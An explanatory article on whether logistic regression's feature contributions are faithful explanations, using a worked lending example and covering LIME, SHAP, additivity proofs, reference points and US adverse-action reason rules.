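# Are linear models' explanations faithful by construction? What the feature contributions of a logistic regression guarantee

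## Logistic regression, feature contributions and faithfulness

Logistic regression is a statistical method for estimating the probability that an event happens, such as an injured patient dying or a borrower defaulting on a loan. The statistician Joseph Berkson, who coined the word "logit" in 1944, did most to develop and popularise it. Since about 1970 it has been the most common model for outcomes that either happen or do not.

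In machine learning, logistic regression also has a reputation for needing no separate explanation. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) calls it one of the prototypical "inherently interpretable" classifiers, meaning models whose form yields useful explanations without further processing. It has this reputation because it computes a weighted sum, so anyone can list how much each input added to the sum, and the list looks like an exact record of what the model did.

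### From features to a probability

The numbers that go into the model are its features. Each feature has a weight, a fixed number that is the same for every case. The model multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the intercept. The result is the score:

score = intercept + (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

A score can be any number, positive or negative, while a probability has to lie between 0 and 1. Odds connect the two. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 0.75 means odds of 3. The natural logarithm of the odds, the log-odds, is zero for an even chance, positive for anything likelier and negative for anything less likely. Logistic regression treats the score as the log-odds of the event. An S-shaped curve, the sigmoid function, then converts the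 score into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Raising a feature by one unit adds its weight to the log-odds. Adding to a logarithm multiplies the number inside it, so this multiplies the odds by e^weight, whatever values the other features have.

Take a lender that wants to predict default from three features: card utilisation (the percentage of a credit-card limit in use), the number of missed payments, and years of credit history. The figures here are invented. The lender's model is

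score = −3.0 + 0.04 × card utilisation (%) + 0.8 × missed payments − 0.1 × years of credit history

and a higher score means a likelier default, the reverse of a consumer credit score. One applicant uses 70% of the card limit, has missed 2 payments and has 5 years of history.

| | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | | | −3.0 |
| Card utilisation (%) | 70 | 0.04 | +2.8 |
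| Missed payments | 2 | 0.8 | +1.6 |
| Years of credit history | 5 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Score | | | 0.9 |

A score of 0.9 means odds of about 2.46 and a default probability of about 0.71.

The last column gives each feature's contribution to the score in this one case, which is its weight multiplied by its value. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) describes the same calculation as a way to get a local view of a logistic regression. Contributions and weights can rank features differently. Card utilisation has the smallest weight in the table but the largest contribution, because utilisation runs up to 100 while few people miss more than a handful of payments. These contributions measure each feature from zero, but other reference points are possible.

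The lender gets the weights from past loans whose outcomes it knows. Any candidate set of weights gives each past borrower a probability of default, and a fitting program looks for the set that makes the recorded outcomes most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. This is equivalent to minimising a total penalty, to which each past loan adds the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to its actual outcome. Had our applicant been one of those past borrowers, a default would have added 0.34 and a repayment 1.24. No formula yields the best weights directly, so the program improves them step by step. The procedure optimises only the fit to the recorded outcomes, which matters when people later read the weights as facts about borrowers.

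### Explanations from the model and explanations added afterwards

A model is intrinsically interpretable if its own form serves as its explanation. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a finished model. Post-hoc methods exist because many models, especially large neural networks, have no form that a person could usefully read.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a well-known method. LIME generates many altered versions of a case, runs the finished model on each, and fits a small linear model to the results, with the versions closest to the original counting most. The small model's weights are the explanation.

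Another family of explanation methods uses the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a team's joint winnings among its players. Each player gets the average amount they add on joining, taken over every possible joining order. With a predictive model, the features are the players and the output is the winnings. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses Shapley values to divide among the features the gap between the model's average prediction and its prediction for one case. Exact calculation takes a lot of computation for complicated models, so SHAP software often approximates the values.

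Both methods return a list of contributions to be added up. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods, including LIME, share this additive form. A logistic regression's score already has it. Lundberg and Lee take this for granted, writing that the "best explanation of a simple model is the model itself" before they turn to more complex models.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, builds on this observation to recommend interpretable models over post-hoc explanations of black boxes. She argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the black-box model completely would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a user generally cannot tell which cases those are. On her account, interpretable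 models avoid this problem because they provide their own explanations, "which are faithful to what the model actually computes".

### Faithful, convincing, understood

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and much of the later literature adopts this definition. The paper separates faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Its example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, since the judge will act on it.

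An explanation can be faithful to a model without being plausible to users, and vice versa. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, point out that a copy of all of a model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. Conversely, one could ask users which features they would rely on and return their answers as the "explanation". They would find it entirely plausible, but it would have nothing to do with the model.

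An explanation that matches the model's outputs is not necessarily faithful either. Rudin describes a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history without using race. Both features correlate with race in the data sets she discusses, so a rule based on race could reproduce the predictions fairly well, but it would be a false account of how the model reached them.

A linear model's weights can be faithful without being understandable. People readily treat them as both because a full copy of the weights can be short, as it is for the lending model, where it takes one line. Ribeiro and colleagues noted that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, no user can be expected to grasp why the model made it, even if they can see every weight. Small models can also be hard to understand. Dervovic and colleagues analysed answers from 36 AI researchers and practitioners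 at JPMorgan, who saw all the weights of logistic regressions with just two features. When participants were asked how far the output would move after a stated change in one feature, the most common answer was "don't know", followed by a wrong answer, and only a few were right. The weights were accurate, but participants were not told what kind of model they belonged to and had only a few worked examples to learn how the weights turned into a probability.

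*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) makes a similar distinction. It considers a linear model's weights undoubtedly faithful if the features are on a common scale, but calls the label "intrinsically interpretable" misleading because a model that a practitioner reads easily may be close to a black box for everyone else.

Jacovi and Goldberg's definition is informal, and no agreed formal definition has replaced it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) still describes most treatments as either informal or tied to one specific test. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue that faithfulness is a common but incompletely specified relation between explanation and model. This lack of precision has practical consequences in lending, where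 American law requires creditors who reject an applicant to state the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues read both the regulation and its purpose as requiring those reasons to reflect the actual basis of the model's decision.

Jacovi and Goldberg also respond directly to Rudin. They write that a model's inherent interpretability is "merely a claim that needs to be verified before it can be trusted", and that its explanations must meet the same standards as post-hoc ones. They had in mind a recent problem with attention mechanisms, the components of many language models that assign a number to each word of the input. Researchers had treated these numbers as built-in explanations of which words mattered, but later experiments cast doubt on that reading. The models did use the numbers in their computation, but that alone didn't show which words mattered.

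Only part of this warning applies to logistic regression. Jacovi and Goldberg were writing about neural language systems. They doubted that strict faithfulness was attainable, because an explanation approximates the model and so loses information, and they preferred to measure faithfulness by degrees. The lending table doesn't approximate the model. Its intercept and three contributions add up to the score exactly, as a short proof confirms for any model of this form. But claims of faithfulness still need to be verified. Anyone who offers the table as an explanation has to say what it explains, and the attention episode shows the risk of skipping that step.

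### The claim and three ways to take it

The strongest claim about linear models is that the explanation is the computation. LIME would have to build a second model to explain our applicant's score, whereas the table lists the multiplications and additions that produced 0.9, so there can be no mismatch between the explanation and the model. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) make a weaker claim in their survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, that explanations from such models are "likely to be more faithful", and then list complications, including correlated features and preprocessing that changes what a feature means.

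A reader may take the sentence "card utilisation contributed +2.8" as a statement about the fitted model, about the data, or about causes.

As a statement about the model, the contribution means that the formula added 2.8 to this applicant's score for utilisation. Anyone with the model can check this by setting utilisation to zero and leaving the other two features unchanged. The score falls from 0.9 to −1.9, and the predicted probability falls from 0.71 to about 0.13.

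Read as a statement about the data, the table means roughly that heavy card use goes with default among borrowers. That can be false even when the table describes the model correctly. Suppose a clerical error had swapped defaults and repayments throughout the lender's records. Every fitted weight would then have the opposite sign, and 70% utilisation would contribute −2.8. The table would still describe the model's sum exactly, but it would be badly wrong about borrowers.

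Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, showed that even with sound data the two aims require different explanations. They compared two versions of the Shapley value. The first credits only features that the model's formula uses. The second accounts for correlations, so it also credits features outside the formula that carry information about those in it. On loans from the peer-to-peer lender LendingClub, they trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by each version, and reset the top-ranked features one at a time to their average values. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the first version's ranking. This result is largely expected, because resetting a feature that the formula doesn't use cannot change the model's output, but the test is the right one for an applicant who wants to know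 how to get a different prediction from this model.

The result reversed when the researchers wanted to explain what produced the data. They simulated patients' responses to a drug from the activity of 40 out of 1,000 genes, fitted a sparse linear model (one that keeps only a few features), and checked which ranking of the genes recovered more of the 40. The version that spread credit across correlated genes did better. The sparse model had tended to keep some genes from each correlated group and drop others that were just as informative, so an explanation strictly true to the model left out those genes too.

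The "+2.8" does not show that high utilisation makes people default, or that paying down the card would make this applicant safer to lend to. A regression coefficient is the change in our *prediction* of the outcome when one feature changes and the others stay fixed. Wasserman (2014), in *Discussion*, complained that many articles and textbooks describe it as the change in the outcome itself. *Comment on "Statistical Modeling"* (2021) describes a case where the outcome causes the feature. A model can still predict the outcome from the feature, but no summary of that model will reveal an effect of the feature on the outcome, because there is none. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, say that confusing feature contributions with causal effects is a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields.

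The word "explanation" makes it easy to confuse an account of how a model works with an account of how the world works. In this literature it generally means the former, as Rudin noted in 2018 and as *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) still spells out in its glossary. An applicant whose letter gives "card utilisation" as a principal reason for refusal isn't given that definition. Suppose a lost job had increased both the card balance and the risk of default, and a relative then paid off the card. The model's probability would drop from 0.71 to 0.13 even though the applicant was still out of work.

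## Why the contributions add up to the model's score

The last column of the lending table adds up to the model's score: −3.0 + 2.8 + 1.6 − 0.5 = 0.9. The same is true for every applicant and every logistic regression, because the contributions are the terms of the formula that defines the score.

### The derivation

Write b for the intercept, w₁, w₂, … for the weights and x₁, x₂, … for one applicant's features. The score is

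s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

and the probability is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). The probability of the opposite outcome, 1 − p, equals e^(−s) / (1 + e^(−s)). Dividing p by 1 − p leaves e^s, so the odds are e^s and the log-odds are s. The log-odds therefore equal the intercept plus the contributions, with no remainder. Someone who has only the intercept and the contributions can recover the score and, from it, the probability.

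Now change the first feature by an amount d, leave the others alone, and subtract the old score from the new one:

(b + w₁(x₁ + d) + w₂x₂ + …) − (b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …) = w₁d

Changing x₁ by a given amount changes the score by the same amount for every applicant, because the other features and the starting value of x₁ cancel out. A fall of 20 percentage points in card utilisation lowers the score by 0.04 × 20 = 0.8, whether it is from 70 to 50 or from 30 to 10, and whether the applicant has missed no payments or six. If several features change at once, their effects on the score add up, whatever the order. For the same reason, a feature adds the same amount to the score whatever order the features are added in, so the averaging in Shapley values makes no difference.

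The derivation doesn't use any data. It holds for an accurate model and for a useless one.

Different lists of contributions can have the same total. The list 4.4, 0, −0.5 also adds up to 3.9, but it gives missed payments a contribution of zero. Researchers exclude such lists with axioms, which are conditions that any reasonable way of dividing up an output should meet. Completeness requires the contributions to add up to the difference between the outputs for this case and for the reference point. A second axiom, which Sarpong and Commey list, assigns zero to any feature that the function does not depend on. Linearity requires that if one model is the sum of two others, its contributions are the sums of theirs.

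Only one set of contributions satisfies these three conditions for a weighted sum. The lending score can be split into small models with one feature each. In the model 0.04 × card utilisation, the other features get zero, so by completeness utilisation gets the whole 2.8. By the same reasoning, missed payments get 1.6 and credit history gets −0.5, and linearity allows these results to be combined for the full score. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves more generally that, for smooth models, any method that satisfies completeness, sensitivity and linearity returns "gradient times input" plus a remainder that vanishes when the model is linear. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes with each feature, which in a linear score is the feature's weight.

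### Testing the weights with infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure of how badly an explanation misrepresents a model. They developed it for black-box models such as image classifiers, but it applies to any model with a numerical output.

The measure starts from a random perturbation I, a list of amounts to subtract from the features. The explanation Φ supplies one number per feature. Multiplying each amount by its number and adding the products, written I·Φ, gives a predicted drop in the output. Running the model before and after the perturbation gives the actual drop. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the two:

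infidelity = average over I of [ I·Φ − (s(x) − s(x − I)) ]²

If the explanation is the weights, the predicted drop is w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + …, and the cancellation shown above means the actual drop is the same sum. The gap is zero for every perturbation, so the average is zero for any choice of perturbations. Suppose the applicant's utilisation falls by 20 points, missed payments fall by one and credit history grows by three years. The predicted drop is 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.9. The formula gives a new score of −1.0, which is 1.9 below the original 0.9.

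Whether other explanations also reach zero infidelity depends on the perturbations. If the only perturbation sets all three features to zero, every explanation with the right total reaches it, including the one that ignores missed payments. If the perturbations vary independently across all the features, only the weights do. This follows from the formula that Yeh and colleagues derive for the explanation with the lowest infidelity, which averages the model's gradients between the perturbed case and the original. A linear score has the same gradient everywhere, so the average is the weights themselves. A reported infidelity of zero therefore means little without a description of the perturbations.

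Yeh and colleagues also measure sensitivity, which is how much an explanation changes when the case changes slightly. They point out that a constant explanation gets a perfect result but is usually vacuous. A linear score is the exception, because its weights are the same for every case and exactly right.

### Testing the contributions by removing features

The weights pass the infidelity test, but the lending table's contributions would fail if used in place of the weights, because the predicted drop in the example would be 59.1 instead of 1.9. Weights describe the effect of a further change, while contributions divide up a total that already exists. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) explain the difference in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* with a model of an investor's capital after ten years: 1.05 × the first investment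 + 10 × the second. The weights show that an extra dollar adds far more in the second investment. But someone who puts $10,000 into the first and $100 into the second gets $10,500 from the first and only $1,000 from the second.

The matching test for contributions is to remove features, by setting them to their reference values, and compare the fall in the score with the sum of their contributions. With zero as the reference point, the lending example has seven possible removals:

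| Features set to zero | Sum of their contributions | New score | Fall from 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 2.8 | −1.9 | 2.8 |
| Missed payments | 1.6 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Credit history | −0.5 | 1.4 | −0.5 |
| Utilisation, missed payments | 4.4 | −3.5 | 4.4 |
| Utilisation, credit history | 2.3 | −1.4 | 2.3 |
| Missed payments, credit history | 1.1 | −0.2 | 1.1 |
| All three | 3.9 | −3.0 | 3.9 |

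The second and fourth columns agree in every row. They would also agree for any other reference point, as long as the contributions use the same one, because moving a feature from x to r lowers the score by w(x − r).

Ancona and colleagues prove that linear models pass this test for groups of every size, and that non-linear models must fail it for single features or for pairs. The second half applies only to models with interactions, meaning features whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. An additive model with curved terms, such as one that adds the square of utilisation to the square of missed payments, still passes. It differs from a linear model only in that its weights are not constant, so the effect of a 20-point fall in utilisation would depend on where the fall began.

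Additivity also resolves a conflict between other tests of faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues constructed a four-feature model for which a different explanation does best on each of three criteria. The criteria are infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score after deleting the features that an explanation ranks highest, which should be large. Sufficiency is the fall after keeping only those features, which should be small. With an additive score, deleting a group of features lowers the score by exactly the sum of their contributions, and keeping only that group lowers it by the sum of the other features' contributions. The features with the largest contributions therefore do best on both criteria. For the lending applicant, utilisation is the best single feature on both. Deleting it lowers the score by 2.8, and keeping only it lowers the score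 by 1.1.

### How an interaction breaks the sum

Suppose the lender adds a term to the model, 0.01 × utilisation × missed payments, on the theory that heavy card use is worse in someone who already pays late. For this applicant the term adds 1.4, raising the score from 0.9 to 2.3.

Setting utilisation to zero now lowers the score by 4.2, which is its old contribution plus the whole new term of 1.4. Setting missed payments to zero lowers it by 3.0, which also includes the whole new term. Setting both to zero lowers it by 5.8 rather than 7.2, because the new term is removed only once. No pair of contributions can match all three results. The simple rule for changes fails as well, since a point of utilisation adds 0.06 to this applicant's score but 0.04 to the score of someone who has never missed a payment.

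The lender could list the product of utilisation and missed payments as a separate feature with its own weight, and the column would add up again. But nobody can change this applicant's utilisation while holding that product fixed, so the separate line for utilisation no longer corresponds to anything the applicant could do.

How an explanation splits a joint effect can decide which reasons a lender gives a rejected borrower. Shanklin and colleagues imagine a model in which a short credit history and high utilisation raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Delinquency adds 3 by itself and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 each to credit history and utilisation, so a notice with room for only two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. But fixing either the credit history or the utilisation alone would lower the score by the full 4. If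 the lender had recorded the utilisation wrongly, the notice would give the borrower no reason to check it. Measuring each factor by the effect of removing it doesn't always work either. When a penalty applies if *either* of two factors is bad, and both are, removing just one changes nothing, so both factors are assigned zero.

### Conditions for an exact list

The derivation holds under five conditions:

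- The score is additive in the model features. For a change of size d to have the same effect everywhere, it must also be linear.
- The list includes every term and the intercept. A reader who saw only the three contributions would compute a score of 3.9 and a default probability of 0.98 instead of 0.71.
- The values are the ones the model received. If the lender's software caps utilisation at 60% before the model runs, the contribution is 2.4, whatever the card statement shows.
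- The quantity being divided is the log-odds, since contributions to a probability do not add up in this way.
- No later step changes the output. If a loan officer overrides the model, or a separate rule rejects everyone with a recent bankruptcy, the contributions still explain the score but not the decision. Shanklin and colleagues restrict their analysis of rejection notices to decisions made by the model and its threshold alone.

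### From codebreaking to credit decisions

People were adding up log-odds by hand long before machine learning. In his 1985 survey *Weight of Evidence*, Good describes how Alan Turing used the method in 1941 to break wartime ciphers at Bletchley Park, where Good worked with him. The weight of evidence for a hypothesis is the logarithm of the ratio of the evidence's probability if the hypothesis is true to its probability if the hypothesis is false. Bayes' theorem then becomes "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence = final log-odds".

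Good illustrates this with a die that is either fair or loaded to show a six one time in three. A six is twice as likely from the loaded die, and any other number is four-fifths as likely. Turing measured the weight of such evidence in "bans", using base-10 logarithms, and in tenths of a ban, or decibans. Good thought a deciban was about the smallest weight of evidence that people could perceive. A six is worth about +3 decibans and any other throw about −1. Ten throws with four sixes therefore add up to about +6 decibans, which multiplies the odds that the die is loaded by about four. The codebreakers called such a total the "score".

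The weights of separate pieces of evidence can simply be added only if the pieces are independent of each other, both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Otherwise, each piece's weight in the sum has to be calculated given the pieces before it. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, use this more general sum to explain the predictions of machine-learning models. They value its separate term for the initial odds because people tend to neglect base rates, and many explanation methods do not show them.

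A logistic regression's score partly resembles Good's equation, with the intercept in place of the initial log-odds and the contributions in place of the weights of evidence. The lender's intercept of −3.0 is the log-odds of default for someone with no card use, no missed payments and no credit history, which need not equal the overall log-odds of default. A weight of evidence depends on how often the evidence occurs in the world, whereas a contribution is a product that the model computes. Good noted the formal link to the logit but doubted that it explained why the logit was useful.

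Naive Bayes classifiers fit Good's scheme more closely. They assume that features are independent within each outcome, so each feature has its own weight of evidence and the weights add up. In *Explaining Naïve Bayes Classifications*, Szafron, Greiner and colleagues displayed these sums graphically for users who might not trust a label alone. In 2006, members of the same group at the University of Alberta presented ExplainD, which extended the idea to any classifier that adds up evidence, including logistic regression and linear support vector machines.

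Other displays resemble a balance sheet. In one example, about a patient who may need knee surgery, the entries are in hundredths of log-odds. A knee that locks counts +172 in favour, and the absence of swelling counts −62. All the entries, including −10 for the prior odds, add up to +195, which corresponds to a probability of 88%.

A nomogram does the same calculation on paper. It has a ruler for each feature, a scale of points, and a final ruler that turns the total into a probability. At ten points per unit of log-odds, the lending applicant would get 28 points for utilisation, 16 for missed payments and −5 for credit history. The final ruler would include the intercept.

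These displays helped people read models that already had an additive form. Rudin argued that the form was a reason to choose such models, at least for high-stakes decisions. Her argument depends on the models being accurate enough. She writes that on structured data with meaningful features, simple classifiers such as logistic regression often perform about as well as complex ones. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set, but interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements.

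Rudin's main example of the alternative is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict rearrest. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the fitted model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be non-linear and may not use race at all, beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. The contributions in ProPublica's model would have added up exactly to that model's score, not to the COMPAS score.

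She also describes problems that an open formula would let people notice. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors, so if clerks mistype 1% of the entries, over half of the surveys contain an error. Some judges may not know that COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, but they could see this from a complete list of its terms.

Mumuni and Mumuni write that a feature's coefficient shows its contribution, with the size giving the strength of the influence and the sign giving the direction. This is imprecise, because card utilisation has a small weight but a large contribution. Shanklin and colleagues observe that a list of numbers does not determine its own meaning. A reader could take it as a set of predicted changes in the score, a ranking, or a way to select the top few features. The derivation proves that the first reading is correct for a linear model's weights. Sarpong and Commey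 caution that axioms single out one well-known method, Integrated Gradients, only after someone has fixed the path along which to average the model's gradients. For a linear score, every path from the reference point gives the same answer, so only the choice of that point still matters.

### The objection that a copy explains nothing

Rudin's argument invites an objection. If a completely faithful explanation is just the model again, someone who asks for one has learned nothing new.

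With the list of contributions, a reader can work out exactly how a change in the applicant's data would change the score, without running the model again. The list adds no information to the model and the data, but it makes these calculations easy. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a score above 0, and this applicant scores 0.9. Paying the card down from 70% to 47.5% of its limit would bring the score to 0, and so would nine more years of credit history. One fewer missed payment would only bring it down to 0.1, but a 2.5-point fall in utilisation as well would close the rest of the gap. The same weights apply to every other applicant. A complete copy of a large neural network would be just as faithful, but its owner would have to run it again for each question, and the answer for one applicant might not hold for the next.

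This reply depends on people being able to do the arithmetic, and the evidence on that is mixed. The JPMorgan participants mostly could not work out how far a probability would move, even when they could see all the weights. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues interviewed ten machine-learning practitioners who were using a tool that displayed weights of evidence. Most answered questions with it, although some struggled with the idea of prior probabilities. Neither study involved loan applicants.

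The objection is stronger when the question is why the model has the weights it does. For example, an applicant may want to know why a missed payment adds 0.8 to the score and not 0.3. The list of contributions doesn't explain this, because it is calculated from weights that are already fixed. Explaining the weights requires looking at the past loans and the procedure that fitted the weights to them.

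## What a contribution is measured against

Card utilisation contributes 2.8 in the lending table. This is the difference between the applicant's score and the score of someone with the same payment record and credit history who never uses a card. Multiplying a weight by a value always compares that value with zero, but there is no reason in the formula to prefer zero as the baseline. A lender could instead compare the applicant with an average applicant, or with people it narrowly accepted. The resulting contributions would be just as exact, but they would give different reasons for the same score.

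### Three exact lists for one applicant

Take any reference point, with feature values r₁, r₂, …, and subtract its score from the applicant's. The intercept cancels:

s(x) − s(r) = w₁(x₁ − r₁) + w₂(x₂ − r₂) + …

The applicant's score therefore equals the reference point's score plus the contributions measured from that point. When every r is zero, the reference point's score is the intercept, and the formula gives the original table.

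Suppose the lender's average applicant uses 30% of the card limit, has missed 0.5 payments and has 12 years of history, which gives a score of −2.6. Suppose also that the lender refuses anyone whose score is above −1.6, a default probability of about 17%. This cutoff is stricter than the 0 used in the earlier example. The applicants the lender narrowly accepts average 50% utilisation, 0.2 missed payments and 8 years of history, which gives a score of −1.64.

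| | From zero | From the average applicant | From narrowly accepted applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the reference point | −3.0 | −2.6 | −1.64 |
| Card utilisation | +2.8 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| Missed payments | +1.6 | +1.2 | +1.44 |
| Years of credit history | −0.5 | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Applicant's score | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The applicant's five years of credit history count in their favour when measured from zero, but against them when measured from the average of twelve years. Both entries are correct. The main reason for the high score also depends on the comparison. It is utilisation when the applicant is compared with zero or the average applicant, but missed payments when they are compared with people the lender narrowly accepted, who use half their card limits but hardly ever miss a payment.

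A baseline of zero combines the best possible values for card use and missed payments with the worst possible value for credit history. Years of credit history can't be negative, so their contribution measured from zero can never raise the score. A lender that took its reasons for refusal from these contributions could never cite a short history, even for an applicant who opened a first account last week.

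If no weight is zero, every list of contributions has a reference point that produces it. Feature i gets a contribution of c when its reference value is xᵢ − c/wᵢ. Some of these reference points describe people who could not exist, but the arithmetic still holds. The axioms described earlier single out one list only after someone has chosen the reference point.

Whatever the reference, a 20-point fall in utilisation lowers the score by 0.8. The reference doesn't affect the difference between two applicants' utilisation contributions either. If another applicant uses 45% of the limit, the contributions differ by 0.04 × 25 = 1.0. A lender can therefore rank applicants by how much utilisation hurts them without worrying about the reference, but its ranking of a single applicant's features can change with the reference.

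### Baseline Shapley values

Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi proposed the baseline Shapley value in 2020 as an alternative to SHAP. It compares the applicant with a single reference point by switching the features one at a time from the reference values to the applicant's, and it averages each feature's effect over the possible orders, as SHAP does.

The average applicant's score is −2.6. Switching utilisation, then missed payments, then credit history to this applicant's values moves the score to −1.0, 0.2 and 0.9. In the reverse order, the score moves to −1.9, −0.7 and 0.9. In both orders, utilisation adds 1.6, missed payments add 1.2 and credit history adds 0.7.

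The general proof is short. With n features, the baseline Shapley value of feature i is a sum over every group S of the other features:

|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [score with S and i switched − score with only S switched]

In a linear score, the bracket equals wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ) for every S, because every other term is the same in both scores and cancels. The fraction in front is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. These shares add to 1, so the total is wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ). For an additive model with curved terms, the same argument gives the value of feature i's curve at xᵢ minus its value at rᵢ.

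Some methods use many reference points. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) compares a refused applicant with several accepted ones and takes a weighted average of the results. With a linear score, this is the same as using the weighted average of those accepted applicants as a single reference point, because the average of w(x − r) is w(x − r̄), where r̄ is the average of r. For the same reason, contributions measured from the average applicant are the averages of the contributions measured from every real applicant, so it isn't a problem that the average applicant has missed half a payment and can't exist.

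The version of SHAP that ignores correlations between features averages over a background set of cases in the same way. For a logistic regression's log-odds, it should therefore return each feature's weight times the feature's difference from its background average. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, checked this with a model that predicts whether medical supplies travel by air. They used 25 representative shipments as the background and estimated the SHAP values from 400 sampled groups of features per shipment. The estimates matched the exact formula to within 0.000005. A different background average would have changed the contributions, but they would still have added up to the difference between the shipment's log-odds and the background's average log-odds.

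*Conditional Weight of Evidence* describes the same limitation for credit decisions. Contributions that add up exactly to the total account for the chosen comparison, but the lender may still have chosen an inappropriate reference.

### Models with more than two outcomes

A second reference is needed when a model distinguishes more than two outcomes. Suppose the lender wants to predict on-time repayment, late repayment and default. Multi-class logistic regression gives each outcome its own weights and score. The probability of an outcome is e^(its score) divided by the sum of e^(score) over all outcomes.

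Suppose the weights for card utilisation are 0 for on-time repayment, 0.03 for late repayment and 0.04 for default. Subtracting 0.04 from all three gives −0.04, −0.01 and 0. For our applicant, with 70% utilisation, every score falls by 2.8. Each e^(score) shrinks by the same factor, which cancels in the division, so the probabilities stay the same, as they do for every other applicant. But utilisation's contribution to the late-repayment score changes from +2.1 to −0.7, and to the default score from +2.8 to 0.

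Data can't show which set of weights is right, because both make identical predictions. Fitting software chooses a set by convention. Some programs set all the weights of one outcome to zero, and others penalize large squared weights, which makes each feature's weights sum to zero across the outcomes. Measuring from a different applicant doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the common shift also changes w(x − r).

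The differences between the outcomes' weights are the same in both versions. Utilisation's weight for default is 0.04 higher than its weight for on-time repayment, so it adds 2.8 to the log-odds of default against on-time repayment. It adds 0.7 to the log-odds of default against late repayment. Both contributions are exact, and each is relative to a specific alternative. The question "why default?" has no such answer when no alternative is specified, because the log-odds of default against the other two outcomes combined involve the logarithm of a sum of exponentials and so are not a weighted sum of the features.

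The original two-outcome model avoids this problem because repayment is the only alternative to default. Its weights are already differences between the two outcomes.

### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders have to choose a reference in practice because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require them to give refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history of the 1976 amendments on why this should help consumers. Applicants who are told that the reason was a recent change of job, or too much existing debt, learn more than those told only that they fell short of the lender's standards. Shanklin and colleagues write that the requirement is also meant to discourage discrimination by making creditors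 explain their decisions.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) officially interprets the duty in its *Comment for 1002.9*, which says that the reasons a creditor gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the creditor used a scoring system, it can cite only factors that the system scored, and it cannot leave out any principal reason. It must give the actual reason even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness, as with the age of a car. The CFPB does not fix the number of reasons, though it thinks more than four are unlikely to help. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) describes four as the maximum, which is stricter than the official comment.

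The creditor doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice may list "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The notice therefore wouldn't show the sign change in the lending example, except through its effect on whether credit history was listed.

Comment 9(b)(2)-5 gives two example methods for selecting factors. A creditor can find the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average, either for applicants "at or slightly above the minimum passing score" or for all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if their results are substantially similar to those of either method.

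For a linear score, both examples are contributions measured from a reference point. The applicant's points for a factor minus a group's average points equal the factor's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the group's average. (The comment assumes that high scores are good, so the signs are the reverse of those in the lending model.) The table above therefore shows the results of both official methods. Comparison with narrowly accepted applicants puts missed payments first, at 1.44, and comparison with all applicants puts utilisation first, at 1.6. For the same applicant and model, a lender that gave only one reason could name either factor and still be using a method that the CFPB accepts.

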